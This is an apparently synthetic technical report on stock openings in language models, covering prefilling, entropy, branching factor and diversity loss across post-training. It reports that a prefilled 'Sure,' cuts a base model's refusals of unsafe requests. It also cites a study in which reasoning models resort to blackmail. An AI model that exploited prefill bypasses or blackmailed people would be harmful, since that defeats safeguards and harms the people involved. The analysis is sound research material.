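# Stock response openings in trained language models and how far they determine what follows

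## What a stock opening is, and what it would take for one to lock in behaviour

Trained language models often begin their answers in one of a few fixed ways. They apologise, praise the question, add a disclaimer, or, when they write out their reasoning before answering, start with a word such as "Okay". A stock opening is the first few words of a response, or of the reasoning before it, when those words recur across many requests that have little else in common. A language model chooses each word based on the words before it, including its own, so an opening could in principle steer everything after it. It could also be a habit that has no effect on the rest of the response. How much an opening matters varies from one to another, and determining this takes some care.

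*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the first word plainly mattered. Wang and colleagues gave Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, this problem: if t(x) = 3 − g(x) and g(x) = √x, what is t(g(16))? The answer is 1, since g(16) is 4 and t(4) is 3 − 2. When they started the response with "Answer", the model wrote "3 − √16" and stopped, which is wrong. When they started it with "Okay", the model worked through the two functions, went back over its steps, and reached 1 after 1,120 tokens. They picked these two responses to illustrate a contrast in style, so the pair proves nothing about openings in general. It does show what "locking in" might look like, since the same model worked differently on the same problem from the first word on.

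### Tokens, base models and post-training

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

Developers first train a model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model responds oddly in conversation. In an example from Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two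 terms and stops.

That further training is post-training, and it usually has several stages:

- Imitation, also called supervised or instruction fine-tuning. Developers show the model requests paired with good answers and train it to predict the answers token by token.
- Preference training. People, or other models, compare answers, and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to those comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs directly.
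- Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model attempts problems, typically in mathematics or programming, and a program rewards it when the final answer is right.

Imitation training scores each token against an example. Preference training and reinforcement learning score the whole response, so the opening gets a share of the credit for whatever follows it.

Some developers publish a copy of the model after each training stage, which lets outsiders see where a habit came in. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several model families released this way. OLMo 2 7B is available as a base model and after each of three later stages: imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 7B has one line of post-training for explicit reasoning and another for conversation, plus a version called RL-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning to the base model with no imitation stage.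 RL-Zero is useful for studying openings because any opening it comes to favour was not learned from example answers in post-training.

Comparing these versions calls for two measures. Entropy describes how spread out a single prediction is:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A certain prediction has entropy 0, an even choice between two tokens 0.69, and an even choice among ten 2.3. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured a median of 0.02 nats when Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was writing its own chat answers, against 1.74 nats when it was reading ordinary web text. Raising e to the entropy turns it into an effective number of options, so that is roughly 1.02 options per token against 5.7.

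KL divergence compares two predictions, P and Q, over the same vocabulary:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

The divergence is zero when the predictions agree and grows as P puts more probability on tokens to which Q assigns low probability. It isn't symmetric, so the order of P and Q matters. Researchers find where in a response training has changed a model by giving the old and new versions the same text and computing the divergence at each position. If each version wrote its own text, an early difference in wording would by itself produce later differences.

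### More of an opening, or a different continuation

Call the request x, the opening c and the rest of the response, the continuation, y. Wang and colleagues split the probability of a response in two:

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

The first factor is how likely the model is to start this way on this request. The second is what it writes after that opening. Training can change either factor or both, and you can't tell which from the overall success rate.

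An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose that on some set of problems, answers with one particular opening succeed 80% of the time and answers with any other opening succeed 40% of the time. Before training, the model uses the good opening on 20% of its attempts:

0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.48

Training then raises the frequency of that opening to 90% and changes nothing else:

0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.76

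Success has risen from 48% to 76%, although the new model behaves exactly like the old one after any given opening. If the opening is a single token, the divergence of the new model's predictions from the old one's is 1.15 nats at the first position and zero at every later position. This kind of training can never raise success above 80%, which is the success rate after the best opening.

Now suppose the good opening stays at 20%, and training instead raises the success rate after all other openings from 40% to 75%. Overall success again ends at 76%, so the overall rates alone can't show which change happened.

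There is a simple way to tell these cases apart: take the openings that the trained model writes and have the old model continue them. In the case where only the frequency changed, the old model now scores 76%. Where only the continuations changed, it stays at 48%. Real training could well do some of each, and then the old model lands in between. (Wang and colleagues ran this check on Olmo-3-7B, as part of an argument that reinforcement learning on mathematics works largely by making good openings more common.)

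### Why writing the opening for the model is a fair test

Comparing responses by how they begin can mislead us about the effect of an opening, because the difficulty of the request can influence both the opening and the outcome. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy problems right and 30% of hard ones, whatever word it starts with, and suppose it starts with "Okay" on 20% of the easy problems and 80% of the hard ones. With equal numbers of each, the answers that begin with "Okay" are 42% correct and the rest are 78% correct. Difficulty is a confounder here, and it produces the 36-point gap even though the opening has no effect.

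So the comparison has to hold the request fixed. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond the Opening*, a study of reasoning length. They force responses to the same questions to begin with each of several first words, and match the results question by question. A supplied opening is one that an experimenter writes and the model continues on its own. This technique is usually called prefilling.

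One might object that a word the experimenter puts in the model's mouth can't be equivalent to a word the model picked. For a person that would be right. Somebody who chooses to begin with "I'm sorry" usually has a reason, and the reason shapes what comes next. Things are simpler for a language model. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, describes one as a process in which every token is a draw from the same family of probability distributions, conditional on the tokens before it. The model is stateless, meaning that it carries no separate record of how those tokens came about. Beckers is interested in what a model would have answered to a different prompt, and the conclusion is pleasingly blunt: run it on the different prompt and see. The argument carries over to openings, because the request and the opening reach the model as one stretch of text.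 For a fixed x and c, then,

p(y | x, c chosen by the model) = p(y | x, c supplied)

Once the request is fixed, the model already samples its opening at random, much as a clinical trial assigns treatments at random, so nothing else can influence both the opening and the continuation.

The equality still holds if the model has, in effect, settled on refusing before it writes anything, because it computes the same things from the request whether it samples "Sure" itself or an experimenter types it. If it leans 99% towards refusing, that lean is equally present when "Sure" comes from a one-in-a-hundred draw and when it is typed in.

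One limit of the test is that "the same opening" has to mean the same tokens, including spacing. Wang and colleagues found that a space or a paragraph break before "Okay" greatly affected how often Olmo-3-7B refused.

A harder problem is that experimenters can supply openings the model would almost never write. G. and Lindsey prompted models with requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and found that post-trained models, unlike base models, tend to choose the same topic repeatedly. When they supplied "Haggis is" after that request, the model's later predictions had higher entropy than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis. They conclude that behaviour after a supplied opening is not the model's natural behaviour. This is consistent with Beckers. The supplied test correctly shows what follows "Haggis is" on the food request, but the model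 almost never writes that opening there, so we can infer little from it about ordinary use.

Inserting text that a model wouldn't have written can also make a causal effect look smaller than it is. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models in a scenario where the models often resort to blackmail, and tried to deter them by inserting sentences of doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models had effects clustered near zero. When they instead sampled from the model itself at that point until it produced a sentence with the right meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases the blackmail was eliminated. These sentences were inserted partway through the reasoning, but the lesson seems to apply to openings too. If an opening that the model would never have written has no effect, that is weak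 evidence that openings don't matter. It's safer to test openings that the model already has a real chance of producing.

### When an opening counts as an attractor

People who work with language models sometimes call the models' habits attractors. The word could cover almost any recurring behaviour, so this report defines it by three measurable conditions. An opening is an attractor if it is frequent, if it changes the continuation, and if the model seldom departs from the associated behaviour once the opening is written. Openings meet some of these conditions but not others more often than one might expect.

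Frequency is the easiest to establish: average p(c | x) over many unrelated requests. It also proves the least. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that, in models of up to 72 billion parameters, the most likely first token is between a thousand and ten million times as probable as the twentieth most likely. Responses that start with the unlikely tokens are nevertheless correct nearly as often. On correctness alone, then, a model can have an overwhelming preference for one opening with little to show for it. (The first token did affect which kind of solution followed, so it would be too strong to call it inert.)

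The supplied-opening test measures causal effect by holding the request fixed, supplying either c or an alternative, and comparing the outcomes. An opening can pass this test even if the model rarely uses it. When Wang and colleagues started Olmo-3-7B's responses with just "Okay", accuracy on competition mathematics was 74.9%, close to the result with the best opening. Without that intervention, the model ranks "Okay" 542nd on average as a first token. Experimenters can use such an opening to change the model's behaviour, but it can't explain how the model normally behaves.

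An opening locks in behaviour only if the model resists departing from it, and this resistance is what people most often fail to test. An opening may make some continuations more likely without ruling out others. "I'm sorry" can lead to a refusal, or to "I'm sorry to hear that" and a page of good advice. Researchers can measure resistance by supplying an opening that conflicts with what the model would otherwise do and counting how often the model returns to its usual behaviour. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, call such a return "prefill resistance", so a high score on their measure means the opening is a weak attractor. Macar and colleagues work in the other direction, removing a sentence from a model's reasoning and counting how many rounds of resampling it takes before the content stops coming back. The same idea applies to openings.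 If researchers block the apology and the model still refuses in other words, the refusal didn't depend on the apology.

The term "attractor" is an analogy from the theory of dynamical systems. MathWorld's *Attractor* defines an attractor as a set of states that neighbouring states approach as the system evolves, and the region from which they approach is its basin. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, observed that there was no agreement on the most useful definition. The analogy fits openings only loosely, because a response is short and finite while the mathematical definition concerns long-run behaviour, and because an opening is where a response starts, not where it ends up. The routine (refusing, say, or deliberating at length) is the better candidate for the attractor, and the opening is more like a point inside its basin. The usage is closer to the original in work on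 long conversations between models, which settle into recurring end states that Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, call "attractor-like".

### Content against routine

Even if an opening passes all three tests, that doesn't show whether the model's behaviour depends on the opening or on the request. For example, a well-behaved model in ordinary use apologises when a request is harmful and says something like "Sure" when it is harmless. The model may refuse because of what the request asks for, and apologise as a way of wording the refusal. Or it may refuse because it has begun to apologise, and refusals follow apologies. Ordinary use can't distinguish these explanations, because the opening nearly always matches the request.

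Supplying the opening breaks the agreement. Crossing two sorts of request with two sorts of opening gives four combinations, and the explanations differ on two of them:

| | Refusing opening ("I'm sorry") | Helpful opening ("Sure") |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Refuses on either explanation | Refuses if behaviour follows content; helps if it follows the opening |
| Harmless request | Helps if behaviour follows content; refuses if it follows the opening | Helps on either explanation |

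If the outcome changes only between rows, the behaviour is tied to the content of the request, and if it changes only between columns, the behaviour is tied to the routine. Both mismatched cells matter in practice, because helping with a harmful request after "Sure" is a security vulnerability and refusing a harmless one after "I'm sorry" is over-refusal.

Wang and colleagues filled in a version of this table for the base model Olmo-3-7B. They used XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones with similar wording, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" A separate classifier judged whether each response was a refusal.

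| Supplied opening | Refusals of unsafe requests | Refusals of safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% |
| "I'm sorry" | 99.4% | 89.1% |
| "Sure," | 17.7% | 3.6% |
| "Okay," after a space | 38.3% | 9.2% |
| "Okay" after a full stop and a paragraph break | 81.9% | 4.2% |

When the opening is "I'm sorry" or "Sure", the model's behaviour depends mostly on the opening. Switching between the two changes the refusal rate by more than 80 points for both safe and unsafe requests, while switching between safe and unsafe requests changes it by 10 to 14. In the last row, where the opening is a paragraph break and "Okay", the model refuses most of the unsafe requests and hardly any of the safe ones, a sharper distinction than it draws with no supplied opening. How far this model's refusals depend on the content of the request rather than on routine therefore varies with the opening.

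The classifier read the supplied words as part of the response, so "I'm sorry" may have made it more likely to label a response a refusal. A response that doesn't refuse also hasn't necessarily complied. With no supplied opening, the classifier rated 62% of the unrefused answers to unsafe requests as harmful, compared with only 1% after the paragraph break and "Okay". The useful effect of the paragraph break and "Okay" on Olmo did not appear in two base models from the Qwen3 family, where that opening led to fewer refusals of unsafe requests. "I'm sorry" and "Sure" affected those models much as the table shows.

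## How often openings repeat, and how much variety post-training leaves

An opening can shape a model's ordinary behaviour only if the model writes it often. Several recent studies found that models repeat themselves a lot, but few looked at openings in particular. Most counted a word or phrase wherever it appeared in a response, so their numbers are only indirect evidence of how often openings repeat.

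### Counting stock words and phrases

The largest count by far comes from *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026), in which 16 open-weight models wrote 1.13 million poems. For every combination of 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects, 19 models each wrote a request, so that the results wouldn't depend on one wording. Given the same request for a haiku about incarceration, OLMo 3.1 32B began with "Cold stone walls confine", and Llama 3.2 3B, a model from another developer and about a tenth of the size, began with "Cold steel walls confine".

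Matthews and Hamilton also looked at the first three words of every poem. The Ministral 3 models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush", across all those forms and subjects. The GPT-OSS models began 7.9% of theirs with "in the hush". Six of the most common openings start with "beneath the" and then mention weight, boughs, the moon, the sky, a hush or an oak. Single words recur even more often. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems.

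The models don't lack vocabulary. Counting only rhymes at most two lines apart, every model rhymed at least 3,794 different words. But the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of all uses, depending on the model, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. That comparison is rough, because the human collection has only 1,442 poems and each model wrote about 70,000. A bigger collection gathers more rare pairs, so its top 1% contains more pairs and covers a larger share of the uses, which probably explains some of the gap. Still, "lazy" seems a fair word for models that have thousands of rhymes and keep returning to a few. The study can't show how much of this comes from post-training, because all 16 models had been through it and there was no base model for comparison.

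Models share some of these habits. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models to pick any word and got "serendipity" 41% of the time. Other habits belong to one family. The Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, and no other model used it in more than 2%. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five assistants had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. So a list of stock phrases for one model may miss most of what another repeats.

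Poems are a special case. The openings that people complain about are conversational ones such as "That's a great question!", and good numbers on these are scarce. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the obvious source, but its current version, dated 1 October 2026, is a critical review with no new model responses. All its quantities come from other studies or from developers' own documents. An earlier version, *The Rise of Verbal Tics in Large Language Models*, was presented as a systematic analysis across frontier models. Any frequencies quoted from that version rest on measurements that the paper no longer includes.

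In their review, Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the exchange needs at that point. They propose two rates: the share of responses that contain the expression, and the share that contain it where a reader judges it unnecessary. If 300 out of 1,000 responses contain an apology and readers find 120 of those apologies unnecessary, the first rate is 30% and the second is 12%. Only the second is a useful measure of habit, because a model that apologises whenever it has made a mistake may apologise often and for good reason.

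Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of either rate for the newest models. They cite an automated audit in which Anthropic scored its models for unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77. These scores don't measure how many answers begin with a compliment.

### Whether old openings fade

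Apologies in refusals are better documented. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, counting a model twice if they ran it both with and without written reasoning. They used GPT-5.5 to label the wording of each refusal, and its apology labels matched human labels on 97% of the 77 refusals they checked.

| Model | Refusals that contain an apology |
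|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 40% |
| GPT-5.3 | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 0% |

Half of the 16 models apologised in 4% of their refusals or fewer. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, and those from early 2026 in 0% to 4%. Both companies have released newer models since. Other developers' models did not all show this decline. Qwen3-32B still apologised in most of its refusals, while the smaller model from the same family seldom did.

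A model can have a stock opening without an apology. The Llama models never apologised, yet they were among the most repetitive. Most of their refusals gave no reason. The 8B model's standard line was "I can't fulfill that request", and the 70B model's was "I can't assist with that request". GPT-4o used a similar line that began with an apology, and 72% of its refusals without a reason were word for word identical.

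Li and colleagues find that newer models vary their wording more and usually give reasons for refusing. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. But some elements are now very common, such as the offer to help with something else, which GPT-5.3 made 85% of the time. The labels cover the whole refusal, so we can't tell from them whether any of these elements has become the new stock opening.

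In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 patient questions to a range of models, three times each, and searched the answers for disclaimers that the model is not a medical professional. These appeared in 26.3% of answers from models released in 2022, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

That decline is striking, but it rests on limited data. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, so an average for that year depends heavily on which models it includes. Sharma and colleagues also didn't count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer, because it doesn't address the model's own limits.

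In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) collected 908 answers that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 gave to patients' questions. The models advised seeing a professional in 97% of them. The advice was more urgent when the symptoms were more serious, which suggests that it was not just a stock phrase.

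Differences in how studies define a disclaimer don't explain all of the disagreement, either. Sharma and colleagues found that by late 2024 GPT-4o had almost stopped including disclaimers when it interpreted chest X-rays. But *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, which used a fairly similar definition, reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays in cerebral palsy. The phrasing of the questions or the exact version of the model may matter. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of low back pain, reports disclaimers in every text answer from ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and in none of their answers about images. Each model answered only 25 text questions and 5 image questions, so the exact percentages mean little, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance.

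Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in Sharma and colleagues' comparison, varied its use of the disclaimer by topic. It added the disclaimer to 80.7% of answers about mental health and 0.3% of answers about medication safety. This may not have been good judgement, since drug interactions seem a reasonable thing to be careful about.

Old stock phrases do sometimes become less common. The evidence for this is strong for apologies in refusals at two companies and weak for medical disclaimers in general. Nobody outside the companies can say why it happens. Li and colleagues ask whether developers removed the apologies on purpose or lost them as a side effect of training for something else, but they can't tell from their data. Sharma and colleagues can't determine the cause either, because developers don't publish the details of this training.

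Another weakness of phrase counts is that researchers have to know which phrase to look for. If a model replaces "I'm sorry" with another fixed line, the number of apologies falls, which looks like an improvement even though the model is just as predictable as before.

### The branching factor

It is possible to measure variety without any list of phrases, by looking at the model's probabilities directly. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use a quantity that they call the branching factor. Picture all the responses a model might write to one request as a tree, with a fork wherever more than one next token is plausible. The branching factor is the average number of branches at each fork, weighted by how likely they are:

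B = exp[ H(y₁, …, y_N | x) / N ]

Here x is the request, N is the number of tokens in the response, and H is the entropy of the whole response. H equals the sum of the average entropies at each position. Dividing H by N gives the entropy per token, and taking the exponential converts that into a number of options, as before.

For example, suppose a base model writes four-token responses, with 10 equally likely choices for the first token, 5 for the second, 2 for the third and 1 for the fourth. There are 10 × 5 × 2 × 1 = 100 possible responses, so the entropy is log 100 = 4.61 nats, or 1.15 per token, and the branching factor is e^1.15 = 3.16. Now suppose post-training leaves 1 choice for each of the first two tokens and 2 equally likely choices for each of the others. There are then 4 possible responses, so the entropy is 1.39 nats, or 0.35 per token, and the branching factor is 1.41.

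The drop from 3.16 to 1.41 compounds because it applies at every token. If responses were 20 tokens long with the same branching factors, the first model could produce about ten billion different responses and the second about a thousand.

No one can list every response a real model could give, so Yang and colleagues estimated the branching factor from 50 sampled responses per request. They also excluded the least likely tokens at each step, so the estimate reflects only plausible options. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, post-trained models generally had branching factors two to five times lower than those of their base models.

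The gap was often much wider at the start of the response, where the branching factor in some models fell from about 12 to about 1.2. A branching factor of 1.2 is roughly what results when one token has a 95% chance and a single alternative has the other 5%. Yang and colleagues compared the effects of post-training, model size, model generation and the amount of detail in the request, and post-training had the largest effect in every task they analysed.

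One practical result is that looser sampling does much less to a post-trained model. On a set of science and mathematics questions, Yang and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that gives unlikely tokens more of a chance, and stopped cutting off the tail. The base model Llama-3-70B fell from 78.0% correct to 63.5%. Its post-trained counterpart fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. (Branching also tends to decline over the course of a response, in base models too, and unexpected text can push it back up.)

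Yang and colleagues think that post-training mostly steers a model onto narrow paths that the base model already contains. They tested this with an existing technique called nudging. The base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each response, but whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller post-trained model, supplied one word. Most of these interventions came early in the response, and the base model's branching factor fell after them. Added ability is unlikely to explain the drop, because the smaller model was far weaker than the base model. A few words in an assistant's style seem to be enough to narrow what a base model writes next.

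Using this experiment as evidence about stock openings calls for caution, because the small model had read the request before it chose its words. A nudge such as "Sure" carries only style, but the nudge might equally be the first word of the actual answer, which would narrow the continuation simply by giving part of that answer.

The supplied openings in the earlier experiments on Olmo-3-7B avoid this problem, because the words stay the same whatever the request is.

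There is also a difference between a narrow choice and a stock opening. The branching factor describes how much a model varies on one request. A stock opening has to recur across many. If C is the opening and X is the request, the two are linked by an identity:

H(C) = H(C | X) + I(C; X)

The left side is the variety of openings pooled over all requests. The first term on the right is the variety that remains once the request is fixed, which the branching factor captures at the start of a response. The last term, the mutual information, is the variety from the model adapting its opening to the request.

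A model that begins every response with "Sure" has a branching factor of 1 at the opening. So does a model that has four openings, uses each for a quarter of requests, and always gives the same one for a given request. Pooled over requests, the first model's openings have an entropy of 0 and the second's have an entropy of log 4 = 1.39 nats, all of it due to the request. Only the first model has a stock opening in the troublesome sense. A fall in branching factor from 12 to 1.2 could occur with either kind of model, so distinguishing them requires pooled counts like those from the poems.

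### Which stage of training removes the variety

Yang and colleagues also measured the branching factor after the imitation and DPO stages of OLMo 2, using a story-writing task. In the 7B model, imitation training cut the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO cut it by 20.5%. In the 13B model, DPO cut it more than imitation did, by 25.6% compared with 14.9%. In a separate set of published models, imitation lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and preference training then lowered it only to about 2.17.

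Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3 7B through its different lines of training. They sampled 16 answers to each request across 15 tasks and removed any written reasoning before comparing the answers. A separate model converted each answer into a vector, placing answers with similar meanings close together, and they measured diversity as the average distance between the 16 vectors. The table gives the diversity left after each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

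| After | Think (explicit reasoning) | Instruct (conversation) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38% | 62% |
| DPO | 34% | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of diversity happens at imitation. Instruct's loss happens at DPO, when measured from the model its training started from. The Allen Institute for AI started Instruct's imitation training from the Think model that had already been through imitation, which was at 38%. Imitation on Instruct's data raised diversity to 62%, and DPO then removed most of that gain. The table shows a larger loss for Instruct at imitation (38 points) than at DPO (23 points) because it measures the imitation loss from the base model.

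The example answers probably explain much of the difference. Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data, and not only the training method, determines where variety disappears. The study doesn't fully separate the effects of data and method, since Instruct also had a different starting point, but it does show that the loss doesn't always happen at the same stage. The OLMo 2 results suggest the same.

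They also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the loss of diversity. When they made the Think models skip their reasoning, diversity didn't recover, and accuracy fell by 8 to 32 points on tasks with checkable answers. The narrowing comes from what the models learned, and changing the format at the time of use doesn't undo it.

RL-Zero, the version that skips imitation and DPO, kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. But the RL-Zero models solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

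Lost variety isn't always bad, because some of it consists of wrong answers that the model has stopped giving. Karouzos and colleagues separated this out by measuring diversity among correct answers only. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the lost diversity on one programming test, 57% to 64% in mathematics, and 83% on a test of following instructions.

### The same content in different words

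Counting phrases can miss a loss of variety in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues also measured lexical variety, by counting distinct words and short word sequences and adjusting for length. On most tasks it held steady or rose after post-training, even as variety in meaning fell. The contrast was clearest in story writing, where the wording became more varied but the stories became more alike. Between the base model and the final Think model, the lexical score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the semantic score fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

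Some of the rise in lexical diversity may occur because base models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves, which would lower their score. Even so, a drop in how often a stock phrase appears doesn't by itself show that a model has become more varied, since it may be giving the same answer in other words.

A lexical score for a whole text can also miss repeated openings. An opening is perhaps five tokens in an answer of several hundred, so a model could begin every answer identically and barely affect the score. The results of Karouzos and colleagues can therefore be consistent with a branching factor near 1 at the first tokens, and with Ministral's twilight openings. Measuring stock openings properly means measuring the first few tokens separately, then checking whether the continuations also resemble each other in meaning. The second step is needed because a model can give many kinds of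 answer after the same opening, or only one kind after many different openings.

### What a model does by default and what it can still do

These measurements all describe what models do when nobody asks for anything different. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes this from what models can still do when asked. It defines "default collapse" as the concentration of a model's responses to a neutral request on one perspective, and "steerability" as the ability to take another perspective when a user explicitly asks for it. A model could in principle have a very narrow default and still take any perspective a user requests.

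The experiments used everyday dilemmas in which, for example, one answer favours the individual and the other the group. Separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 were trained towards each side of six such divides. Under imitation training, the models were choosing the trained side on nearly all new questions well before they had been through the data once, even on topics left out of the training.

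Steerability also declined, but more slowly. At first the models could follow an instruction to answer from the other side, but they followed it less and less as training continued. Dierking and colleagues saw the same pattern with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and with RLHF on Llama-3.1.

They then tested whether the models were refusing the instruction or failing to understand it, by describing a perspective and asking which of two answers expressed it. The models got this wrong on most of the questions where steering had failed, so they had largely lost the ability to recognise the other side's answer. A little further training on recognition alone restored much of the steerability and left the default mostly unchanged.

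This work is about values, and its training was deliberately far more one-sided than a developer's usual mixture. It doesn't show that a model which always begins with an apology has lost the ability to begin differently. But the distinction between a collapsed default and lost steerability is useful for openings, because it determines the remedy. A plain instruction to skip the apology should work if only the default has collapsed, but the model needs more training if steerability is lost too.

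The evidence gives some reason to expect the milder problem. The poetry models had thousands of rhymes that they rarely used. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, steerability lasted longer in free writing than in multiple choice. Some models that could no longer pick the other side's answer from a list could still write an argument for it.

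## Why preference training and reinforcement learning favour a few openings

Preference training and reinforcement learning can turn small differences in the scores responses receive into very large differences in how often a model uses an opening. Much of this effect comes from the objective that developers set, whatever raters prefer.

### How a small difference in reward grows

Let y now stand for a whole response, opening included, and let r(x, y) be the score that a reward model gives it on request x. Training for the score alone has a drastic solution. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out, the best policy then puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, and this is true even if the scores capture human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which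 is a copy of the model from before this stage of training:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The number β sets how much a departure from the reference model costs. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. DPO targets the same objective, as Dierking and colleagues note.

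Suppose two openings start out equally likely, responses that begin with the first one score 0.2 higher, and β is 0.05. The odds in favour of the first opening become exp(0.2 / 0.05) = e⁴, or about 55 to 1, so the model uses it 98% of the time. The branching factor at that point falls from 2 to about 1.1.

Reward models commonly learn from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)). Under that formula, if A's reward is 0.2 higher than B's, raters pick A in only 55 comparisons out of 100. So a preference of 55 to 45 among raters becomes a preference of 55 to 1 in the language model.

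In practice the score also depends on what follows the opening. Adding up over all the responses that begin with an opening c gives

π*(c | x) ∝ π_ref(c | x) · E[exp(r(x, y) / β)]

where the average runs over the reference model's own responses beginning with c. Because of the exponential, the best continuations dominate this average. Suppose opening A always leads to a score of 0.5, while B leads to 0.3 nine times in ten and 0.9 once in ten. B is worse on average (0.36), but with β at 0.05 and equal starting odds, B beats A by about 300 to 1. An opening can take over because it sometimes leads to an excellent answer, even if no rater cares about the opening itself. If raters do care about the opening and nothing else, the optimum changes only how often the model uses it and leaves the continuations alone.

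### When a single mode results, and when it does not

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked whether the objective has a diverse solution at all, supposing that training solved it perfectly. Their main tool is the ratio between any two responses at the optimum:

log [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β

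They call a solution multimodal if every high-reward response has a high probability. Whether that happens depends on the two terms on the right.

When two responses are equally likely under the reference model, only their rewards can make one more likely than the other. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, a difference of 0.1 in reward makes one response about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. This produces a single mode unless the best rewards are almost exactly tied. Even with β at 0.05, two openings that start equally likely stay within a factor of 10 of each other only if their rewards differ by less than 0.115.

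When two responses earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between them, whatever the penalty weight β. This is usual in reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, where every correct answer scores 1. If the reference model starts 95% of its correct answers in one way and 5% in another, the optimum keeps that ratio. Several openings therefore stay common only if the reference model was balanced between them.

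When the rewards and the starting probabilities both differ, exactly one value of β makes the two responses equally likely:

β = [r(y₂) − r(y₁)] / [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)]

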